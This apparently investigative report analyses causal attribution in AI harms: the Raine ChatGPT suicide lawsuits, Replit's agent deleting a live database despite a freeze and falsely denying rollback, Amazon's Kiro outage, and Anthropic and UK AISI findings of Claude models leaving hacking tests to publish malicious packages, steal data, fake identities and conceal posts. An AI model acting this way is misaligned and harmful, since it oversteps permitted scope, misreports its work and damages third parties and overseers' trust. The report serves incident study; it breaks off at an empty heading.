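On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge combined Raine's case with similar ones for joint handling. There were 13 cases in all according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), or 12 according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge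 Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

By early December 2026 Raine's case had not gone to trial, and there was no public ruling on causation or announced settlement.

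Two related suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT. A state case is about whether the chatbot contributed to the killing, and a federal case is about whether it contributed to his suicide. In April a federal judge let the federal case continue separately, according to Daily Journal (2026). A causal claim has to specify the harm, because the same conversations could have contributed to one death and not the other.

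### Why causation is hard to establish

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, though with exceptions. Raine's parents allege that the design of GPT-4o was a "substantial factor" in his death. Under this test, which California usually applies, a cause must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only one. A person's own decision can still depend on what he has read or heard, so the chatbot could have contributed even though Raine acted last.

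His earlier suicidal thoughts also don't settle whether the chatbot contributed to his death. They could have combined with its replies to cause his death, since someone already at risk may be more easily influenced. He had lived with such thoughts for about five years, which suggests that they were not enough on their own. But risk changes during adolescence, and he had recently lost his grandmother and his dog, so he might have died at about the same time even if he had never used ChatGPT.

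Nobody can observe that alternative, and the parties may not have the same one in mind. Raine might have had no chatbot, a chatbot that ended the conversation, or one that alerted his parents, and each could have led to a different outcome. Ending the conversation might have prompted him to seek help from a person, or it might have left him more isolated. The instruction not to quit the conversation could therefore have been meant to protect users, even if it did harm in this case.

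### What the chat logs can and cannot prove

The chat logs are the best evidence of what Raine and the chatbot wrote, and when. An investigator can use them to check whether the chatbot gave a referral alongside a harmful answer, how its replies changed over time and whether any safeguard stopped a conversation. The logs are not enough to establish how a reply affected Raine, what he discussed with other people or what he would have done after a different reply. His statements about his past are also evidence, but the logs alone cannot confirm that they are true.

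Summary figures from the logs are easy to misread. According to the complaint, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The second figure doesn't separate harmful replies from helpful ones, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. Similarly, OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals doesn't show what else those replies contained. The parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to the same answers that gave him dangerous information.

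The parents also say that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The weekly count of flagged messages rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. The last image their son uploaded, which they say showed his preparations, scored zero. An investigator would need to know whether OpenAI recorded these scores at the time or someone produced them later by running the saved messages through the same software. Only scores recorded at the time could show what the company's systems had detected while he was alive.

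Each side has chosen which parts of the chats to emphasise. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, according to *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, an automated news summary from Particle.news and so a weak source. Outsiders cannot check whether the quoted passages are typical until the court releases the transcripts.

### Population data and re-run tests

Researchers could learn more about the risk by comparing many users. Suppose 2 in every 100,000 teenagers using a chatbot with strong safeguards die by suicide in a year, compared with 5 in every 100,000 similar teenagers using one with weak safeguards. Three of every five deaths in the second group would be above the first group's rate. The probability that weak safeguards were a but-for cause of a typical death in that group would be at least 60 percent, by the same reasoning as in the clinic example.

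These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Distressed people may use chatbots more, so comparing heavy and light users could make a harmless product look dangerous. A company could get better evidence by introducing a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, but researchers would still have to link the company's records to death records. An average can also hide opposite effects, because the overall rate will not change if a chatbot prevents as many suicides as it contributes to.

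Re-run tests could examine an earlier causal step: whether and how OpenAI's design affected the chatbot's replies. With OpenAI's cooperation, an investigator could regenerate a harmful reply with and without the memory feature, or under older and newer rules.

The test becomes less reliable after the first new reply, because Raine's next message responded to what ChatGPT had actually written and may make no sense after a different answer. The investigator would then have to simulate Raine's side of the conversation, and no simulation could establish whether he would have lived.

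### How lay people judge causation

If the case reaches a jury, the jurors will have to make this judgement without such data. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) mentions Raine's death as an example of the problem, but its five experiments use a fictional bank hack. Adults in Britain and the United States read a short account and rated how far each party had caused the outcome, from 0 to 100. Each party was rated separately, so the ratings need not add up to 100, unlike the Miami jury's percentages.

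The fourth experiment recruited 160 people and included the AI's developer. In one version, a malicious user tells the AI to hack a bank, and the developer has released it despite knowing that it could suggest such attacks. In the other, the user asks only for quick money and leaves the AI unsupervised. The AI chooses to hack the bank, and the developer has failed to test it properly. The average causal ratings were:

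| | User requests the hack | AI chooses the hack |
|---|---|---|
| User | 85.7 | 38.1 |
| AI system | 54.3 | 73.3 |
| Developer | 77.9 | 81.8 |

Participants therefore rated the developer as highly causal in both versions, even though it was furthest from the harm. In an earlier experiment without a developer, they had given the user who asked only for money a rating of 50.9 and the AI 79.5. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer made people see the user as less causal, but not the AI. The evidence for that contrast is weak. That user's rating fell by about 13 points, which was statistically significant, and the AI's fell by 6, which was not, but the two drops did not differ significantly from each other. The malicious user's rating did not fall.

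The third experiment is closer to Raine's case in that a human acts last. When an AI told a man to make money and he decided on his own to hack a bank, participants rated him at 92.7 and the AI at 27.4. When the AI told him to hack the bank, they rated him at 84.4 and the AI at 56.3. These versions did not include a developer.

These results suggest that how each side presents the case could matter. Jurors who think of Raine as someone who knowingly misused a product may see him as the main cause. Those who focus on the parents' allegation that OpenAI rushed its safety testing may see the company as a major cause. But participants judged a crime against a bank, with the facts already settled, and every developer they read about had done something wrong. The experiments cannot show how jurors would judge a careful developer, or a teenager who harmed himself.

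### A finding for Raine

Raine's own act was a but-for cause, as it is in any suicide. This does not imply blame or exclude other causes. OpenAI's contribution involves two claims, one about how its design affected the replies and one about how the replies affected him:

| | From design to replies | From replies to death |
|---|---|---|
| Act or omission | OpenAI offered a chatbot whose safeguards could weaken in long conversations, as it acknowledges | ChatGPT allegedly gave Raine dangerous information and discouraged him from alerting others |
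| Causal role | Contributing factor | Contributing factor; but-for role undetermined |
| Probability | Likely | Likely, if the quoted replies are accurate and typical |
| Confidence | Moderate | Low |
| Rival explanations | Raine got around safeguards that were otherwise working; untested | His earlier risk factors explain the death and the replies added nothing; untested |
| Evidence custody | OpenAI holds the model and internal records | The family has chats from his devices; OpenAI reportedly filed full transcripts under seal |
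| Date of revision | 5 December 2026; to revise if OpenAI releases test or training records | 5 December 2026; to revise if the court releases the transcripts or hears expert evidence |

The quoted chats, OpenAI's admission and its test scores all support the first claim, but nobody has published a re-run of the conversations, so confidence in it is moderate. The second claim depends mainly on passages the parents selected, and neither side has published evidence of how such replies affect people at risk.

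## Coding agents that damaged live systems: Replit and Amazon

In Raine's case, the last causal step depended on a person's state of mind. When a coding agent deletes a database, most of the steps from request to damage happen in software, which can record them. But the software may belong to several companies, and outsiders seldom see the records. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted an entrepreneur's live database. In December 2025 part of an Amazon cloud service went down, reportedly for 13 hours, after engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes.

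### From a request to a deleted table

A coding agent writes and runs software in response to requests in ordinary language. Suppose a shop owner asks one to tidy up her customer list. The agent adds its maker's standing instructions and a list of tools to her request, then sends everything to a language model. A second company may have trained the model, and a third may host it. The model returns a command that would empty the customer table. The agent passes the command to the database, which runs it if the agent's access rights allow it.

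Any of five parties could have prevented the loss. The model developer could have trained the model to ask before deleting anything, and the tool maker could have blocked destructive commands. The cloud host could have kept a copy of the table. The shop could have given the agent a test database, and whoever set the access rights could have given the agent read-only access. The tool maker and the shop are both deployers, so saying "the deployer was at fault" would not identify which of them was meant.

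### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run subscription software businesses. In July 2025 he tried "vibe coding" on Replit, describing software in plain language and letting AI write it. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he built a prototype within hours and on 17 July called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. A day later he complained that Replit was covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

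By then Lemkin had declared a freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the data was real but the app was a demo, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

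The freeze seems to have been only an instruction in the conversation, although Fortune (2025) described it as a protective measure meant to prevent changes to live systems. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, wrote afterwards that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a freeze, and on 20 July he reported that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds. The well-known detail that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters is also uncertain, because SaaStr connects the warnings with the freeze, but in The Register's article they follow a complaint about 4,000 records of fictional people.

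The agent could reach live data because Replit used one database for previews, testing and the published app. Asked whether this was partly its own fault, SaaStr wrote that it never imagined the databases would be the same one. On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion "unacceptable". NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and announced better backups and a mode for planning without touching the code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while published apps use another.

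### The agent's account of itself

Lemkin asked the agent leading questions about what it had done. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one in which he had already stated the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze. The agent agreed with all of it and added that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to score the damage, it gave 95 out of 100.

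Other evidence confirms parts of this confession. Masad confirmed the deletion, and the conversation contains the order to stop. The claim about recovery was false. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. According to TechTarget, Masad explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That explains why the agent didn't know about the rollback, but not why it confidently denied that recovery was possible.

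No record could confirm that the agent "panicked", and a model's explanations after the event are weak evidence. Asking the model again may not help much. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which other researchers gave models identical wrong claims, sometimes as the model's own earlier thought and sometimes as a message from a user or tool. The models explicitly corrected the claim more often when it seemed to come from a user or tool, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The tasks were mathematics and logic, but an agent that has written that recovery is impossible may well be a poor judge of whether that is true.

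Fortune also reported that the agent admitted "panicking in response to empty queries", and SaaStr repeated the sequence in its own explanation. Both accounts depend on the agent's text for this detail, so an investigator should count them as one source. The detail matters because if the queries did come back empty before the deletion, something else may already have been wrong with the database. Only a log of the commands and their results could settle whether they did. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such statements from an AI.

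### A finding for Replit

The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page lists the company as both developer and deployer. SaaStr's account does not name the language model behind the agent, and if another company trained it, the listing omits that company. Neon, the database company that supplied the technology behind Replit's saved checkpoints, may be another party.

| | Replit | The model's developer | Lemkin |
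|---|---|---|---|
| Act or omission | Let the agent change the live database, with no enforceable freeze | May have trained a model that runs destructive commands against instructions | Kept using real records after the agent had made unauthorised changes |
| Causal role | But-for cause | Undetermined | Contributing factor |
| Probability | Very likely | None given | Likely |
| Confidence | Moderate | Undetermined | Low |
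| Rival explanations | The agent would have reached live data by another route; untested | Replit's instructions and program code produced the behaviour; untested | He would have lost the same 100 hours with invented records; untested |
| Evidence custody | Replit holds the command log | Replit, and possibly the developer | Lemkin and Replit hold the conversation |
| Date of revision | 5 December 2026; to revise if Replit releases the log | 5 December 2026; to revise if Replit releases the log | 5 December 2026; no revision pending |

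The finding against Replit is based on its chief executive's admission, the company's later documentation and the messages Lemkin published. A complete log of the commands, query results and model version is missing. An investigator who had that log could repeat the session using a different model or separate databases.

### Kiro and the Amazon interruption

The *Financial Times* reported the Amazon incident in its February 2026 article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Its four anonymous sources said that engineers had allowed the Kiro agent to make certain changes and that it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The incident interrupted one customer-facing system for 13 hours.

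Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It blamed a misconfigured *role*, a set of access rights, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. A spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless users configure it otherwise, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* places the region in mainland China.

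The *Financial Times* reported a second outage, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* also mentions two incidents, but it relies on the *Financial Times* and so adds no independent support.

Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree much less about the December incident. The sources said Kiro deleted the environment, and Amazon said in its statement that the engineers had given it too much access. Neither denied the other's claim, and they could both be right.

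### Do "user error" and "AI error" exclude each other?

If both accounts are accurate, the misconfigured role and Kiro's choice would both be but-for causes of the outage, like the bulk permission and the model's fault in the clinic example. Cost Explorer would have stayed up if a narrower role had blocked the deletion, or if the agent had chosen a smaller repair under the same broad role. The phrase "user error, not AI error" therefore presents as alternatives two things that can both be true.

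Amazon is right that a person with that role could have caused the same interruption, which shows that the role was dangerous. But according to the newspaper, Kiro set off this interruption, so it was still one of the causes. A better defence would be that a competent engineer would have made the same choice, because deleting and rebuilding an environment is sometimes a sensible repair. Kiro's action would still have been a cause, but it would be odd to call it an error.

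Kiro requests authorisation by default, and neither account explains why this did not prevent the deletion. An engineer may have knowingly approved the deletion, or somebody may have switched the requests off. The request may also have been too vague for anyone to see what approving it would do, in which case the fault would lie partly with the tool's design.

The user in this case was an Amazon engineer, working with Amazon's agent on Amazon's service. A customer who could not open Cost Explorer has no reason to care whether the engineer or the agent erred, but Amazon also offers Kiro to outside developers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation that the engineer did. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that one person's mistake could previously get through unchecked.

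| | Amazon's engineers | Amazon as Kiro's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Act or omission | Gave the agent a role with too much access | Supplied an agent that chose to delete the environment |
| Causal role | But-for cause | But-for cause |
| Probability | Very likely | Likely |
| Confidence | Low | Low |
| Rival explanations | The task needed that access, and the fault lay in how Kiro used it; untested | An engineer ordered the deletion or knowingly approved it; untested |
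| Evidence custody | Amazon holds the access settings and its internal postmortem | Amazon holds the record of Kiro's session |
| Date of revision | 5 December 2026; to revise if Amazon publishes the postmortem | 5 December 2026; to revise if Amazon publishes the session record |

Confidence is low in both columns because all public information comes from a company with a stake in the findings or from anonymous sources. TechRadar notes that Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly. That report, together with the session record, could raise confidence in both findings to moderate.

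### One owner for each layer

Some of these disputes would be shorter if the parties had divided their duties beforehand. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, offers a way to do this in its AI Shared Responsibility Framework, which CoSAI (2026) describes as assigning exactly one responsible party to each component of an AI system. It has five layers. The last column below applies them to Lemkin's project:

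| Layer | Duties include | Owner in the Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Rules for using AI, legal compliance | SaaStr |
| Information | Deciding which data an agent may reach | SaaStr or Replit |
| Application | Guardrails and access controls | Replit or Lemkin |
| Platform | Hosting, security, identity management | Replit and its suppliers |
| Model provider | Documenting and disclosing the model's weaknesses | The model's developer |

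The middle rows are ambiguous because Lemkin was both a user of Replit's product and the developer of his own app. Under the framework, responsibility moves from end users towards application developers and platform providers as agents become more autonomous. Whether it would move towards or away from Lemkin therefore depends on whether he is classed as a developer or a user. Replit marketed its service to people who cannot program, so treating him as a user seems fairer, but the parties would have had to agree on that in advance.

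For Kiro the framework does less, since Amazon would own nearly every layer. The useful division there is between teams inside the company.

A list of who owns each duty also doesn't show what caused an incident. CoSAI proposes asking which layer's controls failed, but in both incidents controls may have failed at several layers. An owner can neglect a duty without affecting the outcome, or do everything the framework requires and still contribute to the harm. CoSAI itself links ownership to cause too quickly when it writes that nobody inside Air Canada had clearly owned the question of what its chatbot could promise, since the tribunal's record doesn't show whether anybody did.

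### Finding the faulty step automatically

Lemkin knew which agent had deleted his data. In larger systems, several agents pass work to one another over hundreds of steps, and an early mistake may surface much later. Researchers are therefore trying to automate *failure attribution*, which means identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step from the log of a failed task. The decisive step is roughly the earliest mistake that settled the outcome. "Agent" here means a software component, such as a planner or a web searcher, not a company.

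The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 expert-labelled logs of failed runs. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm and average about 9 steps, while the other 58 come from hand-built systems and average about 52. The roughly 14 percent success rate that Shah cites for finding the decisive step comes from the paper that introduced the benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide that advises keeping humans involved, reports that the best method in that paper found the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and that some methods did worse than random guessing.

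Results have improved a good deal since. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to turn the log into a map of which steps fed into later ones. A second model then works backwards through the map from the failure, checking each link against the log. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) picks out the steps connected by handovers or repeated content and gives the model only those in detail.

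| Method and test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best method in the original 2025 paper, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, shorter Who&When logs | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, longer Who&When logs | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, all of Who&When, given the tasks' correct answers | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, LongRCA, a set of logs averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

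A small specialised model, *ASCon* (2026), reached 81.6 percent for agents and 63.9 percent for steps, but on different data, so its scores can't be ranked with the others. The best methods still miss the exact step about three-quarters of the time on long logs, where investigators most need help.

Failures are hard to attribute partly because logs are incomplete. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that at least 21 percent of its cases cannot be attributed reliably for that reason. They collected 220 failures with complete records, including 44 from a coding agent. One method found the step that caused the failure 17 percent of the time from outputs alone, 30 percent from the full record, and 33 percent when it could also re-run the system. A company that releases only its agent's messages,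 without the instructions and data behind them, withholds much of what an investigator needs.

High scores can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that naming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on some sets. When an agent gives up, no single step ruins the task, so by convention people label a step near the end. In their own collection, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did little better than chance. *Who&When Pro* avoids the labelling problem by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting a fault, which gives 12,326 failures with a known cause. Inserted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

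Choosing the decisive step can also involve a judgement about duty. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, if one agent makes a mistake and a second agent fails in its job of catching it, the second agent's failure is the decisive step. Under that rule, the blame in the Kiro case would fall on an engineer who had the job of reviewing the deletion and let it through, or on Kiro if there was no such reviewer. Amazon and the newspaper's sources could therefore run the same software on the same log and get different answers if they disagreed about whose job it was to stop the deletion. An investigator can begin a re-run test at the step identified by such a method, but should not count that step as a separate class of evidence.

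## Models that attacked real targets during tests in 2026

Neither Replit nor Amazon has published the session records that could settle what its agent did. Two sets of incidents from 2026 are much better documented, because the organisations running the models kept the transcripts, re-ran parts of them and published the results. In both sets, AI models taking a hacking test attacked people or companies unconnected to the test. Anthropic found four such incidents in tests of its own Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found another in July 2026, carried out mostly by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

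The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. The *test builder* creates the practice network. The *tester* runs the model on it and is therefore a deployer. In Anthropic's incidents, an outside partner was the test builder, and Anthropic was both developer and tester. AISI used its own practice networks, so it was both tester and test builder.

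### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then began searching its old test records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

The same partner had built all the environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The safeguards that normally block hacking requests were off, as is standard in such tests. None of the prompts listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

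| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reached the internet early on and called it part of the simulation | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Could not find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
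| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically during the test | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident and could not end the task | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's private information |

PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages for threats.

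### How Anthropic revised its attribution

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures. Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning traces, so the company concluded that the models had attacked real targets by mistake. On 31 August Anthropic announced an in-depth analysis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It published the results on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also blames the models. The assessment describes two faults: *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, meaning that it is willing to keep pursuing a task even when that could harm someone.

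The first attribution relied on the model's statements, one of the weakest kinds of evidence. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". For the second attribution, Anthropic read the traces more thoroughly, questioned the models at different points in the transcripts, re-ran tests and examined the models' internal activity.

Anthropic still calls the misconfiguration the proximate cause and believes that the incidents would not have happened in an isolated environment. The September assessment adds a second cause, the models' conduct, which the July report had treated as an understandable error. As in the dispute over Amazon's Kiro, evidence for one cause does not rule out the other.

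Anthropic also revised its count of incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model had internet access. Staff noticed the gap while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, so preparing for an outside investigation improved the record before METR published anything. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

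### Re-running the Mythos 5 attack

The Mythos 5 transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions. The model reached the internet at about action 30, settled on its plan by about action 67 and published the package at about action 1,400. Anthropic wanted to know whether an honest mistake about the simulation explained the attack.

Anthropic's investigators first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs after only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic takes this as evidence of bias, but the comparison isn't quite fair because only the original model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, which gave it a good reason to interpret odd evidence as simulated.

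The re-run tests are stronger evidence. The investigators returned to actions 58 and 67, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue for five turns. In some re-runs they added details typical of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificates, and in others signs of a fake. With realistic details added at action 67, the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But the model went on acting outside the exercise in about 45 percent of re-runs, whichever details it saw.

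Making Mythos 5 doubt that it was in a simulation had no clear effect on its attacks. The doubt should have reduced them if the model had attacked only because it took the internet for a simulation. When the investigators added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with its original plan, although in 22 percent of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 therefore responded to whether a target was real, but it needed far more proof than a careful person would before stopping.

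Another test measured how long an instruction lasts. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took before the harmful step:

| Position of the reminder | Re-runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the step | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
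| No reminder | 0% |

The model's own recent activity seems to have influenced it more than the instruction did. Adding a sentence to the opening prompt may therefore not prevent such incidents, because the sentence would be hundreds of turns old by the time it mattered.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tools detected a signal that the setting was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools' output is sometimes made up.

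### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote plainly that its target was a real website with real users, but assumed that the site belonged to the exercise. Asked during the attack whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When the investigators then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. The re-run tests show the same pattern in its actions:

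| Information added to the transcript | Re-runs in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission changed the model's behavior, but more evidence that the company was real did not, because the model had already accepted that. Whoever wrote the prompt left out a list of permitted targets, and that omission is therefore a plausible but-for cause of Opus 4.7's attack. The test does not prove this, because the operator's note was more forceful than an ordinary list and appeared close to the attack. Anthropic also found that the effect of reminders weakened with distance in this transcript.

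A single transcript can also make a model look better than it is. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when investigators re-ran that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. In another test they gave it a permitted way to abandon a broken task, and in every re-run it quit within four turns of finding that its target was down. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. Two of the four incidents might therefore have ended harmlessly if the model had had a working way to quit.

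### Other models in the same position

Anthropic also placed other Claude models at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan and sampled one turn from each. Mythos 5 held back about 23 percent of the time. Of the newer models, Mythos 5.1 held back about 85 percent of the time and Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the equivalent point in the research model's transcript.

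Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, because a single turn in another model's transcript reveals little about what a model would do from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code, in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, did so in 21 and 22 percent of runs, so the results show that Mythos 5 was unusually bad more than they show steady progress. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary conditions, because another AI ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour.

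If the newer models' rates are used as the alternative, the calculation from the clinic example gives a probability of at least 60 percent that Mythos 5's particular faults were a but-for cause of the harm in a typical run. That figure applies to the real incident only if the simulation resembled it closely enough.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic examined whether the bias came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Mild forms of the bias fell from 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's practice sessions early on to 2.0 percent at the end, whereas they should have become more common if the rewards had encouraged them. In about 0.025 percent of sessions, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated, which was true. Much of Claude's training takes place in simulations,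 and Anthropic suggests that this may make the models more likely to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, some of the bias would be an ordinary habit rather than a tendency to favour convenient conclusions.

The best clue to the cause is Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one had practised on tasks designed to teach it to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the other version much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks the omission "likely did contribute" to the model's conduct.

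To test whether these exercises reduce biased reasoning, Anthropic went back to a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and trained it with more of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased, the half-trained copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the new version 2.8. This supports the claim that the exercises reduce bias, but Anthropic had expanded its collection of exercises since making Mythos 5, so the result may overstate the effect of the original ones.

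Biased reasoning also can't fully explain the harmful actions. Opus 4.6 scored worse on that scale than Mythos 5, yet took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often in the simulated exercise. Mythos 5 may have been more persistent or better at carrying out an attack. The models also trained on different mixes of tasks, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause, and Anthropic reports that it did not find one.

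### The AI Security Institute's incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test of seven models across two practice networks. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone objected publicly, the agent altered its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

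The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, but it also had more runs than any other model whose total AISI gave:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

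Most of the actions belong to one long effort by one agent, so counting runs is fairer than counting actions, which exaggerates the evidence. If Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally prone to such conduct, and every run had been independent, a gap at least this large would have arisen by chance about 2 percent of the time.

But the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, as reported in CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, the GPT-5.6 Sol run reused access tokens left by another agent. Some runs also had a faulty prompt, and the institute has not published how many of these each model had. The July figures are therefore some evidence that the models differ, but the gap could partly reflect differences in the conditions of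 their runs.

### A comparison under equal conditions

The institute's researchers later removed most of that uncertainty. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios, two to five times each. Every scenario had a permitted target and a tempting outsider, such as the maintainer of a software project. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider. Their figures appear below beside Anthropic's for any severely harmful action, a broader measure from a different set of simulations:

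| Model | Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |

Since the scenarios were the same for every model, the gap between 60 and 7 percent must come mainly from differences between the models, but it does not show what in their training caused those differences. A low rate also does not always mean restraint. GPT-5.5 usually gave up because of practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have carried out the attack. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have lowered its rate.

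### How much did the institute's own choices matter?

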